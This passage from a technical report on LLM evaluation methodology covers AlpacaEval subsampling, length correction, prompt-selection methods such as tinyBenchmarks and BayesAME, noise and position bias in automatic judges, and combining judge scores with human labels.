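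AlpacaEval can cap the number of prompts it scores, but its PyPI documentation doesn't mention random selection, so the cap can't be relied on to give a random sample. If the prompts in the file are grouped by source, a short run could miss some sources altogether. It is safer to draw the subsample first and give the software only those prompts.

The developer should also fix the subsample before seeing any results. If a developer draws ten random subsamples of 100 prompts from a fully scored test set and reports the highest score, that score will be about 7 points above the full-set score on average. Stopping a run as soon as a gap becomes significant is a less obvious form of the same mistake. Testing for significance at five evenly spaced points during a run, and stopping at the first significant result, raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 14%.

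AlpacaEval's developers advise choosing evaluation data by how well it separates models, but they also warn that this "can push users to select data to support the hypothesis" they want to confirm. Even an honestly chosen subsample becomes less reliable if a team uses it to pick the best of a hundred model versions, since the winner will have won partly because it suited those prompts. The team can then score the winner and its closest rival on the 605 unused prompts as a fresh test.

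### The length correction on few prompts

A length-controlled win rate needs more prompts than a raw one, because the regression that Dubois and colleagues use fits three parameters to the verdicts on the tested model alone, and a subsample has fewer verdicts.

Ordinary linear regression gives a rough estimate of how much correcting for length increases the sampling error. Estimating a score at equal length multiplies its variance by about 1 + (*m*/*s*)², where *m* is the average difference in length between the tested model's answers and the reference answers, and *s* is the standard deviation of that difference. If the two sets of answers are equally long on average, the correction adds almost nothing to the variance. If the tested model's answers are longer by *s* on average, the variance doubles, and the standard error at 100 prompts rises from 5.0 to 7.1 points. AlpacaEval's regression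 is logistic and penalises large coefficients, so the real increase will differ.

Scoring fewer prompts also leaves less data for setting the penalties. The procedure repeatedly fits the regression on four-fifths of the data and checks it on the rest, so with 100 prompts it fits on 80 and checks on 20. The Thai–English translation paper set a minimum of about 400 items for this correction, which seems reasonable given how small those samples are.

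The standard error that AlpacaEval prints is for the raw win rate and may be too small for the corrected one. A developer can estimate the corrected win rate's standard error with a bootstrap that refits the regression on every resample. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages but reasonable for complicated estimates like this one. The bootstrap tends to do poorly on small samples, so it is better suited to several hundred prompts than to 50.

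### The judge's error at every sample size

Sample size does not affect the judge's systematic error. If a judge adds 5 points to a model's win rate on average, it does so whether it scores 50 prompts or all 805.

An equal bonus for both models cancels out when the developer compares them. An unequal one does not. Suppose people like two models equally, but the judge overrates one of them by 5 points because of its style. With plain verdicts, win rates near 50% and a correlation of 0.5, these are the chances that the developer finds a significant difference:

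| Prompts | Average measured gap | Standard error of the gap | Chance of a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 805 | 5 points | 1.8 points | 81% |
| 200 | 5 points | 3.5 points | 29% |
| 100 | 5 points | 5.0 points | 17% |
| 50 | 5 points | 7.1 points | 11% |

Scoring more prompts makes this false finding more likely, because it measures the judge's preference more precisely. Arawjo found the same problem in simulations and warns against running significance tests on uncorrected judge scores, even when the judge agrees well with people. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk of a false positive was highest when common measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call "almost perfect".

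The judge's bias is still in the scores from the smaller samples in the table, so those samples are not more accurate. With 100 prompts, the developer would fail to detect a real 5-point difference as often as this false one.

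## Tests of shortened evaluation sets

AlpacaEval's developers tested smaller samples in 2023 and concluded that a quarter of the prompts could be enough. Other researchers have since tried to improve on random sampling by choosing prompts that represent the rest and predicting the full score from them. These methods can nearly halve the error when the new model resembles earlier ones, but some have about three times the error of a random sample when the new model is stronger than earlier ones.

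### AlpacaEval's resampling study

To find out how many prompts it takes to tell two models apart, AlpacaEval's developers drew prompts at random for each pair of models on a short version 1 leaderboard and counted how many a paired t-test needed to reach p < 0.05. Fifty prompts were enough for most pairs, and 150 were enough for 74 of the 78. In the documentation on PyPI, they suggest cutting the test set by a factor of four, to about 200 prompts, when models differ in performance by similar amounts.

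Those gaps were very large. The short leaderboard in the documentation lists nine models, from text-davinci-001 at 15.2% to GPT-4 at 95.3%. The study must have included more, since 78 pairs require 13 models. Half of the 36 pairs among the nine are more than 30 points apart. Only three pairs are less than 8 points apart, which is about the smallest gap detectable with 150 shared prompts. Based on the standard-error formula alone, we would expect 150 prompts to be enough to separate nearly all of these models.

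The result doesn't apply to models with close scores, since even the full set is too small to detect a 3-point gap reliably. The developers also used a lenient criterion, and requiring an 80% chance of detecting each gap would have taken about twice as many prompts.

The developers also compared AlpacaEval's five sources, using 80 prompts from each so that no source benefited from being larger. The Self-instruct prompts separated the models least. The developers suggest that one could drop these prompts, but they leave explaining the result to future work.

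Dropping Self-instruct would remove 252 of the 805 prompts and change what the score measures. If one model leads another by 2 points on those prompts and by 10 on the others, its lead is 7.5 points on the full set and 10 without Self-instruct. The larger gap is easier to detect, but it overstates the difference for a user whose requests resemble the full mix. The developers also warn that a set of unnatural instructions could separate two models clearly but rank the weaker one first.

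### Predicting the full score from chosen prompts

A random sample of 100 prompts may contain several that test much the same thing and miss other kinds of request altogether. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, try to avoid this by using the results of models that have already answered every prompt. The simplest version of their method has four steps:

1. Collect the scores of many past models on all 805 prompts, which gives each prompt a list of scores, one per model.
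2. Group the prompts whose lists are similar, so that a model tends to win or lose on a whole group together. In each group, pick the prompt closest to the centre, called the anchor.
3. Have the new model answer only the anchors, and have the judge compare those answers with the reference answers.
4. Average the results, weighting each anchor by the size of its group. An anchor that stands for 16 prompts counts twice as much as one that stands for eight.

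This works only if the old patterns also hold for the models being tested. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the simple version was less accurate for 40 models specialised in fields such as code, biology and finance. A specialised model may do well on an anchor but badly on the questions it represents.

### Item response theory

The version that Maia Polo and colleagues recommend describes each prompt with item response theory, a family of statistical models used in standardised tests such as the SAT. A model that wins on ten hard prompts has shown more ability than one that wins on ten easy ones, and item response theory takes this into account. In its simplest form, the chance that a model with ability θ wins on a prompt is:

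P(win) = 1/(1 + e^(−(αθ − β)))

β is the prompt's difficulty, and α is how strongly the result depends on the model's ability. With α = 1, a model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of success on a prompt with a difficulty of 0 and a 12% chance on one with a difficulty of 3. A model with an ability of 2 has chances of 88% and 27% on the same prompts. If α is close to zero, every model has about the same chance, so the result reveals little about ability.

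The researchers estimate α and β for all 805 prompts from the past models' results. They then estimate θ from the new model's results on 100 anchors, and the formula gives the new model's chance of winning on each of the 705 prompts it never answered. In practice they describe ability with several numbers, because a model can be good at one kind of task and poor at another. They also blend the prediction with the weighted average of the results on the anchors. That average gets more weight when there are more anchors, or when the formula predicted past models' results poorly.

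AlpacaEval 2's judge gives probabilities, but the formula describes wins and losses. The researchers therefore convert each verdict to a win or a loss, using a cut-off that keeps the total about the same. This part of the calculation ignores how confident the judge was.

### The result on AlpacaEval 2

Maia Polo and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2 results from 75 models to predict the win rates of 25 others. With 100 of the 805 prompts, their best predictions were within about 2 points of the full-set win rate on average. The predictions were about as accurate when the researchers used only the oldest quarter of the 100 models to predict the rest, which were up to six months newer.

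A random sample of 200 prompts was as accurate as the 100 chosen ones. Both were probably more accurate because most models then had low win rates against GPT-4 Turbo. For a model with a 15% win rate, the formula for plain verdicts gives an average error of 2.7 points with 100 random prompts and 1.7 points with 200. At a 50% win rate, the average errors would be 3.7 and 2.4 points.

Choosing the prompts therefore saves about 100 comparisons per model. If GPT-4.1 both answers and judges, a full run costs about $5.40, so this saves 67 cents. The method also needs past results from the same judge, and most of AlpacaEval's stored results come from retired judges. Rejudging the stored answers of 75 models with GPT-4.1 would cost about $150. A developer would have to test more than 200 new models to recover that cost, and the method would be relying on patterns learned from models of 2023 and 2024.

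### Choosing the next prompt during the run

Maia Polo and colleagues tried an adaptive version of their method, which chooses each prompt according to the model's earlier answers, much as some computerised exams choose questions. The estimates improved, but the program took more than five minutes to run, longer than a full run of AlpacaEval version 2.

*BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer adaptive method. The program starts by estimating that the new model will do about as well on each question as past models did on average. Questions with similar past results are expected to have similar results again, so each new answer also changes the estimates for related questions. The program then picks the question that should most reduce the uncertainty about the full score. It stops when the estimate of that score has settled and its 95% interval is narrower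 than a limit the user sets.

Stopping once the confidence interval reaches a chosen width is safer than stopping as soon as the gap between two models becomes significant. Stopping based on width doesn't depend on the size of the gap, so it doesn't favour finding a difference.

Adaptive selection makes comparisons between models less precise than a shared set would, because each model may answer different questions. BayesAME has a version for evaluating several models together. It first scores all of them on the same random 10% of the questions, then uses each model's results to help predict the others'. This required fewer questions when the models' results were highly correlated, as they often are for versions of the same model. When the models had little in common, it did slightly worse than evaluating each one separately.

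A team that only wants the best of many versions can reduce the number of comparisons further by dropping weak versions early. For example, it could score 20 versions on 50 random prompts, the best 10 on another 50, the best five on another 100, and the best two on the remaining 605. That takes 3,210 comparisons instead of 16,100, and the last round tests the two finalists on prompts that weren't used to select them. The first round could eliminate the best version by bad luck, especially if many versions are within a few points of one another. In that case, though, the team loses only a few points.

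### Models stronger than the earlier ones

Developers usually test a new model because they hope it is better than its predecessors, so a useful prediction method has to work for stronger models. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt tested this in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025). Cordero Encinar and colleagues report that the paper questioned whether deliberately choosing the questions helps at all, and found that the plain average of a random sample was hard to beat when the new models were outside the range of the past ones.

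Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, found the same weakness in their own method. It adds questions one at a time, favouring those whose results are most informative about the full score and overlap least with the questions it already has. A regression then predicts the full score from the results on single questions and pairs of questions. They compared this method with others on seven right-or-wrong benchmarks, using 30 past models and 10% of the questions. These are the typical (root-mean-square) errors, in points:

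| Method | New models similar to past ones | New models stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, plain average | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Regression on chosen questions | 1.9 | 11.4 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| Random sample, corrected average | 3.0 | 3.6 |

For the last column, the methods learned from models in the bottom half of the leaderboard and predicted the scores of the top 30%. The regression went from the best in the table to the worst. It put about a quarter of the pairs of strong models in the wrong order, compared with about an eighth for the plain average of a random sample.

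The regression fails on strong models because it mostly picks questions that were of medium difficulty for the past models. A much stronger model may answer nearly all of them correctly, so the results don't show how strong it is. The regression also tends to pull extreme scores towards the middle. Its accuracy seems to depend more on a model's strength than on its family. When Bowyer and colleagues predicted the scores of models from families that the regression had not learned from, its typical error was still 1.9 points, compared with 3.3 for a random sample.

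The corrected average in the last row is the method that Zhang, Dorner and Hardt proposed for stronger models. It starts with a random sample and uses past results to estimate whether that sample was unusually easy or hard. Suppose a new model wins 48% of its comparisons on 200 random AlpacaEval prompts. A regression on past models' results predicts that it should win 45% on those prompts and 42% on the other 605, so the sample was probably a little easy. The method subtracts the 3-point difference, scaled by the share of prompts not yet scored:

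48 − 3 × 605/805 = 45.7%

If the regression is consistently 20 points too low, the error appears in both predictions and cancels out, which makes the method much safer than predicting the full score directly. However, the gain over the plain average is modest, and the two confidence intervals overlapped on the stronger models.

Cordero Encinar and colleagues are more optimistic about choosing questions. They took the ten best models on each benchmark as the new ones, left out the next 20%, and learned from a random half of the remaining models. They summarised the error over all possible subset sizes, giving more weight to errors in large subsets. Compared with the plain average of a random sample, BayesAME reduced this error by the following amounts:

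| Type of score | New models similar to past ones | New models stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 20–37% | 10–31% |
| Mostly the probability given to the right answer | 32–63% | 29–50% |

They conclude that choosing questions helps, but on right-or-wrong scores most of the improvement had other causes. When many questions have identical past results, BayesAME picks questions at random, and it did so in seven of the 12 right-or-wrong tests. In the other five, choosing the questions lowered the error by only 5–13% compared with random questions and the same estimation method.

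On right-or-wrong scores from stronger models, a version of Zhang, Dorner and Hardt's corrected average had an error within 8% of BayesAME's, so the two groups disagree less than it seems. Both find that past results can improve the estimate from a random sample, even for stronger models, and that predicting the full score directly by regression is risky. In the BayesAME tests, such a regression had 4 to 15 times the error of the plain average on right-or-wrong scores from stronger models.

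### Few or no past results

A benchmark with a new judge, much like a new benchmark, has few past results to learn from. The method in *Learning More from Less* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) needs only ten past models. It records each one's internal activations as the model finishes an answer. These activations describe a question in more detail than ten marks of right or wrong. The new model only has to answer the chosen questions, but the developer must be able to read the past models' internals.

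On three benchmarks, this method's average error with ten questions was 1.6 to 4.0 points lower than random sampling's. With 50 questions, it was only 0.5 to 1.3 points lower. The researchers drew the past and new models at random from the same pool, so these results don't show how well the method would work on stronger models.

*Coresets Before Score Sets* (Yao, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for choosing prompts from their text alone. An embedding model turns each prompt, together with its answer or other marking information, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The method then picks prompts one at a time so that every prompt in the full set has a close match among those chosen. Across 35 benchmarks and 18 leading models, it preserved the models' scores better than 12 other methods, with subsets of 70 to 200 prompts. However, the researchers used past results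 to tune one setting, which determines how many similar prompts each chosen one can represent.

This approach suits AlpacaEval now because it doesn't rely on a retired judge or outdated models. But AlpacaEval has no correct answers to add to the text, and two prompts on the same subject can differ greatly in difficulty. Yao and colleagues also take a plain average within each benchmark. On AlpacaEval, that could give an unusual prompt as much weight as one that represents dozens of others, so a developer should weight each chosen prompt by the number of prompts it represents.

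### Judged preferences and right-or-wrong questions

Of these methods, only tinyBenchmarks has results on AlpacaEval. Bowyer and colleagues, Cordero Encinar and colleagues, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues mainly used questions with known answers. Some of their experiments used finer scores, such as a summary's overlap with a reference text or the probability a model gave to the right answer, but none of these scores was a judge's preference between two answers. The benchmarks Yao and colleagues used also come with answers, tests or constraints to check against.

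The difficulty of an AlpacaEval prompt depends partly on the judge and the reference answer. If the judge favours long answers, models that write long answers will tend to win on the same prompts, and the method may group prompts by how much a long answer helps. The chosen prompts can then predict the full win rate accurately, including the judge's bias. Maia Polo and colleagues predicted only the raw win rate. The length-controlled win rate would be harder to predict, since 100 prompts are probably too few for the length correction.

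The BayesAME results are somewhat encouraging for AlpacaEval 2, because past results were more useful when scores were finer than right or wrong, and AlpacaEval 2's verdicts are also probabilities. Researchers could check whether this holds for judged preferences without paying for new comparisons, because AlpacaEval's repository stores the judge's verdict on every prompt for each model on the leaderboard. They could learn from the weaker models, predict the strongest ones and compare the error with that of a random sample.

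## Noise from the judge that more prompts do not remove

If a developer repeats an evaluation, the win rate may change because the judge changes some of its verdicts or the tested model writes different answers. Both add noise to each prompt separately, so they average out over many prompts, and the ordinary standard error already includes them. Switching to another judge may also change the win rate, but more prompts do not remove this difference. If a judge tends to favor one model's answers, that bias affects the model's results on every batch of prompts, and the standard error does not include it.

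### The same judge on a rerun

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini each compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict. GPT-4o mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on eight pairs and GPT-4.1 mini on ten, but each judge also had eight pairs on which more than 20% of its verdicts differed from the most common one. The highest rate was 56%, which could exceed 50% because the judges could also declare a tie.

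These were hard conditions, since both answers in each pair were good and the judges ran at a temperature of 1, which makes a model's output more random. At a temperature of zero, the average fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. Yagubyan also calculated that a majority of 11 votes matched the majority of all 50 about 95% of the time on average, but the 15 least stable pairs needed 15 votes to reach even 90%.

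On AlpacaEval itself, Ayyagari measured how often two reruns gave different verdicts on the same pair, again at a temperature of zero. They differed 0.24% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. (This measure runs up to twice as high as Yagubyan's for the same judge.)

Even the highest of these rates has little effect on a win rate. If two reruns disagree on a share *d* of prompts, rerun noise accounts for *d*/2 of the variance of a plain verdict. For Sonnet 4.5 that is 0.049, out of a total of 0.25 at a 50% win rate. Averaging an unlimited number of reruns over all 805 prompts would lower the standard error only from 1.8 to 1.6 points.

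Yagubyan seems too pessimistic about the larger gaps in warning that a benchmark of 100 questions would contain about 14 wrong outcomes per run, enough to reverse gaps of up to 10 points with "non-trivial probability". The changed verdicts go in both directions and mostly cancel. At a flip rate of 13.6%, rerun noise adds a standard error of at most 3.4 points to each model's win rate on 100 prompts, so it would reverse a 10-point gap at most about once in 50 runs.

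Ayyagari's leaderboards are consistent with this. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the top one, top three and top five contained the same models in all ten reruns. Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B swapped places in four reruns, but their win rates were nearly equal, at 39.6% and 39.3%. Uncertainty from the choice of prompts alone made four of the nine pairs of neighbouring models too close to separate, and adding rerun noise did not change that number.

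### Fresh answers from the tested model

Rerunning the judge on stored answers doesn't measure how much scores would vary if the AI system also generated new answers. Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) measured both sources of variation in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, using 120 expert-level questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. They collected three sets of answers from each of three AI systems and had a panel of three judges grade every set three times. The accuracy of GPT-5.5 Thinking had a standard deviation of 0.45 points between sets of answers and 0.15 points between gradings of the same set. Across the three systems, scores varied 1.6 to 3.1 times as much between sets of answers as between repeated gradings. Shaik and colleagues conclude that money is better spent on collecting more answers than on more grading.

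There were only three sets of answers per system, and the grading was unusually consistent. The judges checked each answer against specific claims written by experts, and a majority vote decided the grade. An AlpacaEval judge chooses the preferred answer without such a list, so its verdicts probably vary more, relative to the variation in the answers.

Other evidence on fresh answers is mixed. Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, fresh answers usually add more noise than the choice of questions does. On a software benchmark, the noise from fresh answers was about six times as large for two training runs from the same starting point. Those tests had known answers. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models scored one another's answers to MT-Bench questions from 1 to 10, with ten fresh answers to each question. The scores varied far more between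 questions than between answers to the same question, and the estimated variance from fresh answers was zero for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Scores near the top of the scale have little room to vary, so AlpacaEval's pairwise verdicts could be more sensitive to a fresh answer than these results suggest.

### Anand's experiment and the error formula

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured how much judges differ in which models they favour and how this affects a benchmark's precision. The main experiment covered 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations). Nine judges each scored the systems' answers from 0 to 5 three times, giving 350,000 judgements in total. The prompts came from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 and a set that Anand selected for how well it separates models.

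At first, 99.8% of the repeated requests returned exact copies of the earlier response because the service relaying them had cached it. Such caching hides rerun noise and makes the judge look perfectly consistent.

Since the judges all scored the same systems on the same prompts, Anand could split the variation in scores into its sources. With *P* prompts, *J* judges and *R* repeats, the error variance of a model's average score is:

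error variance = V(model × prompt)/*P* + V(model × judge)/*J* + V(model × prompt × judge)/(*P* × *J*) + V(rerun)/(*P* × *J* × *R*)

The model-by-prompt term reflects the fact that models do well on different prompts. The model-by-judge term reflects judges' preferences for particular models, and the three-way term covers preferences that appear only on some prompts. The difficulty of a prompt and the strictness of a judge don't appear in the formula, because they raise or lower both models' scores equally. The minimum detectable difference between two models is then:

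1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

Only the model-by-judge term is not divided by *P*, so adding prompts doesn't shrink it. A judge that likes headings will favour a model that uses them on new prompts too. Averaging over several judges does shrink the term, because other judges might dislike headings. The algebra is standard in educational testing, where the judges are examiners. Anand's contribution was to measure how large the term is for language-model judges.

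### Scores from 0 to 5 and choices between two answers

With 0–5 scoring, the judge noise that more prompts do not remove was large. Increasing the number of AlpacaEval prompts from 30 to 805 lowered one judge's minimum detectable difference only from 0.58 to 0.41 points.

Anand also reports reliability, the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences between models rather than error. A conventional minimum is 0.8. The table gives the highest reliability a single judge could reach with unlimited prompts, and the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 with 30 prompts.

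| Source of prompts | Limit, all nine judges | Limit, six current judges | Current judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 1 |

The full panel of nine includes a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one, so the column for current judges better reflects present practice. The limit also depends on the scoring instructions. On matched material, it rose from 0.623 to 0.798 when Anand replaced the general instructions with MT-Bench's own, which use a 1–10 scale and include reference answers for some questions.

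AlpacaEval's judge chooses between two answers, and Anand tested this kind of judging in a smaller experiment. Four judges compared 12 models with GPT-4o mini on 24 prompts, twice in each order. After Anand dropped incomplete data, 11 models and 19 prompts remained. The limit for a single judge was now 0.986, and one judge would reach 0.93 with 24 prompts. Evidently, judges who disagree about whether an answer deserves a 3 or a 4 can still agree on which of two answers is better.

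But the models in this experiment were easy to rank. The oldest was GPT-3.5 Turbo, and win rates ranged from 10% to 87%, with a standard deviation of about 28 points. The judges' disagreement about particular models had a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. Disagreement of that size is negligible when ranking this group, but it is a serious problem when comparing two models 5 points apart.

Han and Kim's five judges disagreed much more when they ranked nine strong systems. On AlpacaEval, Ayyagari's judges agreed better, with any two of them ordering at most three of the 45 pairs of models differently. One of those disagreements involved Claude Haiku 4.5, the judge that almost never changed its verdicts. It ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite above the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash in all ten reruns, while Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked them the other way round every time. Rerunning either judge would never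 have revealed the problem. (One of Ayyagari's two corrections for length made the judges agree.)

### What a subsample costs

Anand's pairwise figures make it possible to calculate what a smaller sample costs when the choice of judge also counts as a source of error. The paper gives one judge's minimum detectable difference as 19.1 points with 30 prompts, 10.1 with 500 and 9.8 with 805, and the model-by-judge variance as 0.0011. Working backwards, the terms that shrink with more prompts add up to about 0.11 divided by the number of prompts. For 200 prompts, this gives:

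across judges: 1.96 × √(2 × (0.11/200 + 0.0011)) = 0.113, or 11.3 points

one fixed judge: 1.96 × √(2 × 0.11/200) = 0.065, or 6.5 points

| Prompts | Claim about one fixed judge | Claim that must hold across judges |
|---|---|---|
| 805 | 3.2 points | 9.8 points |
| 200 | 6.5 points | 11.3 points |
| 100 | 9.2 points | 13.0 points |

Both columns are correct, and which one to use depends on the claim being made. A developer who uses GPT-4.1 to compare two versions of a model may only want to know which version GPT-4.1 would prefer on more prompts like these. GPT-4.1's preferences are then part of what the developer is measuring, so the model-by-judge term drops out, and the resulting figures are close to the 3.5, 6.9 and 9.8 points that the ordinary sampling formula gives for plain verdicts. Someone who says that one model is better than another, without naming a judge, is claiming that other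 capable judges would agree. The judge is then one draw from many possible judges, and its own preferences count as error.

Scoring 100 prompts instead of 805 nearly triples the minimum detectable difference for a claim about one judge. For a claim across judges, the increase is only a third, because results from the full set were already imprecise.

The right-hand column is much less certain than the other. It depends on a variance of 0.0011, estimated from four judges and 11 models. Anand's other estimates of that variance, from a single order of presentation or without the 2023 models, range from 0.00034 to 0.00207. Across that range, the smallest gap detectable with unlimited prompts varies from 5 to 13 points. The 0.0011 estimate combines both orders, yet it is higher than the estimate from either order alone for nearly the same models. Averaging two orders can't raise the true variance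 above the variances of both, so part of the figure is probably due to chance.

The figure also applies to a varied group of models. Two versions of one model usually write in a similar style, so a judge that favours one is likely to favour the other about as much, and most of that preference cancels when the two are compared. For such a pair, the true minimum detectable difference across judges probably lies between the two columns.

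### The answer shown first

When a judge compares two answers, their order can affect the verdict, a problem that scoring one answer at a time avoids. In Anand's experiment, a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. This advantage varied between models, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25, so putting every model in the same position would not cancel it out.

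AlpacaEval's software randomises the order of the two answers, which avoids most of the judge's position bias. A model's win rate rises by about 4.3 points when its answers are shown first and falls by about as much when they are shown second. In a sample of 100 prompts, the tested model's answer might come first 55 times and second 45 times, which would shift its win rate by only 0.4 points. Ayyagari always showed the reference answer first, so the win rates in the full study may be a few points too low or too high, although reversing the order in a pilot with two unequal models changed the ranking little.

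Judges differ in which position they favour, so position bias could make results wrong in either direction. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested three judges on pairs of summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second on 794 of these and whichever came first on one. GPT-4o mini also leaned towards the second position, while DeepSeek V4 Flash was nearly neutral. In *The Format is the Filter* (2026), DeepSeek and Qwen judges slightly favoured the second position, and a Nemotron judge strongly favoured the first.

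Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o mini favours the first answer, which is the opposite of the *BayesJudge* result. Yagubyan bases this on answer A winning the majority on 21 of 29 questions. But GPT-4o mini had written every answer A, and the order changed at random between trials, so the judge may have favoured its own writing rather than the first position.

The size of Anand's effect is typical. Norman and colleagues measured how far the share of wins for the first position departed from 50% on MT-Bench. Across their 21 judges, the departure ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B, with a median of 4.5. Anand's 8.6-point advantage is equivalent to a departure of 4.3 points. Qwen 3 8B was also one of the most repeatable judges, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992, because a judge that follows position gives the same verdict whenever the order is the same.

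Han and Kim's five judges gave the same verdict in both orders 78% to 89% of the time. Judging each pair in both orders removes the effect of order from each verdict, but it doubles the number of judgements. The extra expense is worthwhile when individual verdicts matter, for instance as training data. For a win rate, a random order is enough, and the money is better spent elsewhere.

### Splitting a budget between judges and prompts

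For 0–5 scoring on MT-Bench, Anand calculated how best to divide a fixed number of judgements between prompts and judges, and found that repeating a judgement was never worthwhile. The best split was 30 prompts and four judges for 120 judgements, and 108 prompts and ten judges for 1,080.

Zhu and colleagues propose shuffling the prompts and assigning them to the judges in turn, so each answer still gets only one verdict. They tested this on MT-Bench with five judgements per question. A single judge, drawn at random, disagreed with the full panel about which model ranked first 51% of the time. The disagreement rate fell to 27% when all five judges scored the same answer, and to 20% when the judges rotated over five fresh answers.

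Applying the same idea to Anand's pairwise figures suggests a large gain at no extra cost. If four judges each take a quarter of the prompts, the model-by-judge variance falls to a quarter, and these are the minimum detectable differences across judges:

| Prompts | One judge | Four judges in rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 805 | 9.8 points | 5.6 points |
| 200 | 11.3 points | 8.0 points |
| 100 | 13.0 points | 10.3 points |

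Using four judges on 200 prompts would detect a smaller gap between models than using one judge on 805. This requires sending both models' answers to a given prompt to the same judge, since one model might otherwise get stricter judges. It also assumes that the judges cost about the same and that their preferences are unrelated. Anand found that open-weight judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family, so using four judges from one company would help less.

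More judges do not guarantee a better ranking. The majority vote of Han and Kim's five judges ordered the systems less accurately than either of the best two judges did alone. Han and Kim also tested the common advice to trust a result only if a judge from another company confirms it. Requiring agreement between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the two judges closest to the human voters, removed no mistakes, because each made only one and it was the same one. Requiring GPT-6 Luna to agree with either of them left a result for only eight of the 23 pairs of systems on which voters had a clear preference, and seven of those results were correct. The second judge helped by filtering out Luna's mistakes, but someone without human votes wouldn't have known which judge was making them.

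Some methods decide how to allocate judgements during the evaluation. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) assigns repeat judgements to the answers whose scores vary most, and *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends this to several judges with different prices. Both aim for an accurate score on each answer. They would help little with a model's average over hundreds of prompts, where the noise from rerunning the judge is already small.

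### Gains reported in published papers

To see whether published results exceed these limits, Anand searched a sample from a collection of 628 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found 227 that compared systems using a language-model judge. These papers reported 53 improvements in win rate, with a median of 7.0 points. Of these, 37 (70%) were smaller than the minimum detectable difference with one judge at the benchmarks' usual size, and 51% were still too small with two judges. All 17 improvements on MT-Bench were also below that benchmark's limit.

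The 70% figure uses the stricter standard, under which a result must hold across judges, so it does not mean that 70% of the improvements were due to chance. If a paper claims an improvement only under one named judge, the median gain of 7.0 points is more than twice the 3.2 points needed with 805 prompts. The limits Anand applied were also measured with one set of models, prompts and judges, and with GPT-4o mini as the reference, while the audited papers used others. The audit supports the narrower conclusion that a typical published gain is about as large as the disagreement between judges, so a reader can't assume that another judge would confirm it.

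Few papers report enough for readers to check for this noise. Only 19.8% said whether the evaluation had been run more than once, 15.9% controlled the order of the answers, and 45.8% reported any measure of uncertainty. A language model extracted these figures. A person who coded 30 of the papers without seeing the model's results found that a similar share, 16.7%, said whether the evaluation had been repeated. The text gives the total as 227 papers, but the caption of the table with these rates gives it as 92.

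### Reliability and agreement with experts

A panel of judges can give consistent scores that are still wrong. Anand tested this on SummEval's expert-rated summaries. Going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) with the experts' order of the 16 summarisation systems rose only from 0.596 to 0.710, and stopped improving well before the largest panel. The judges recovered the experts' top three systems only 23% to 32% of the time, compared with 19% by chance, and larger panels did no better.

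Relative to the real differences between systems, the experts disagreed about particular systems roughly three to five times as much as the language-model judges did, and crowd workers disagreed even more. Some of the gap between the judges' ranking and the experts' may therefore come from noise in the experts' ratings. But that noise can't explain why the correlation stopped rising while the judges were still becoming more consistent with one another. Adding judges averages out the preferences that differ between them, but not the ones they share, which can be measured only with human labels.

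## Correcting automatic scores with a small human-labelled sample

Human labels cost far more than automatic verdicts, so a developer can usually afford only a few. A developer with 805 prompts and money for 100 labels can use the automatic judge's verdicts on every prompt, use the 100 labels alone, or combine the two.

### Precision against bias

When the win rate is near 50%, a judge's score on all 805 prompts has a standard error of 1.8 points, compared with 5.0 points for a human win rate from 100 random prompts. But the judge's score also contains its systematic error, or bias. The typical total error is:

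total error = √(standard error² + bias²)

If the judge overrates the model by 3 points, the total error is 3.5 points, and the judge's score is a better estimate than the 100 labels. If it overrates the model by 8 points, the total error is 8.2 points, and the labels are better. The bias at which the two are equally accurate depends on how many labels the developer buys. The costs below assume AlpacaFarm's rate of about 30 cents per crowd label.

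| Human labels | Cost | Standard error | Judge's score is better if its bias is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $15 | 7.1 points | 6.8 points |
| 100 | $30 | 5.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 200 | $60 | 3.5 points | 3.1 points |
| 400 | $120 | 2.5 points | 1.8 points |

A judge's bias distorts a comparison of two models only to the extent that it differs between them. That difference may be small for two versions of one model, but it can be large, since GPT-4's automatic win rate in AlpacaFarm was 9 points above its human win rate.

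A small sample of labels can't show which case applies. If the judge and the human labels disagree on 30% of prompts, 100 labels estimate the judge's bias with a standard error of 5.5 points. It would take about 460 labels for a bias of 5 points to be barely statistically significant.

### Prediction-powered inference

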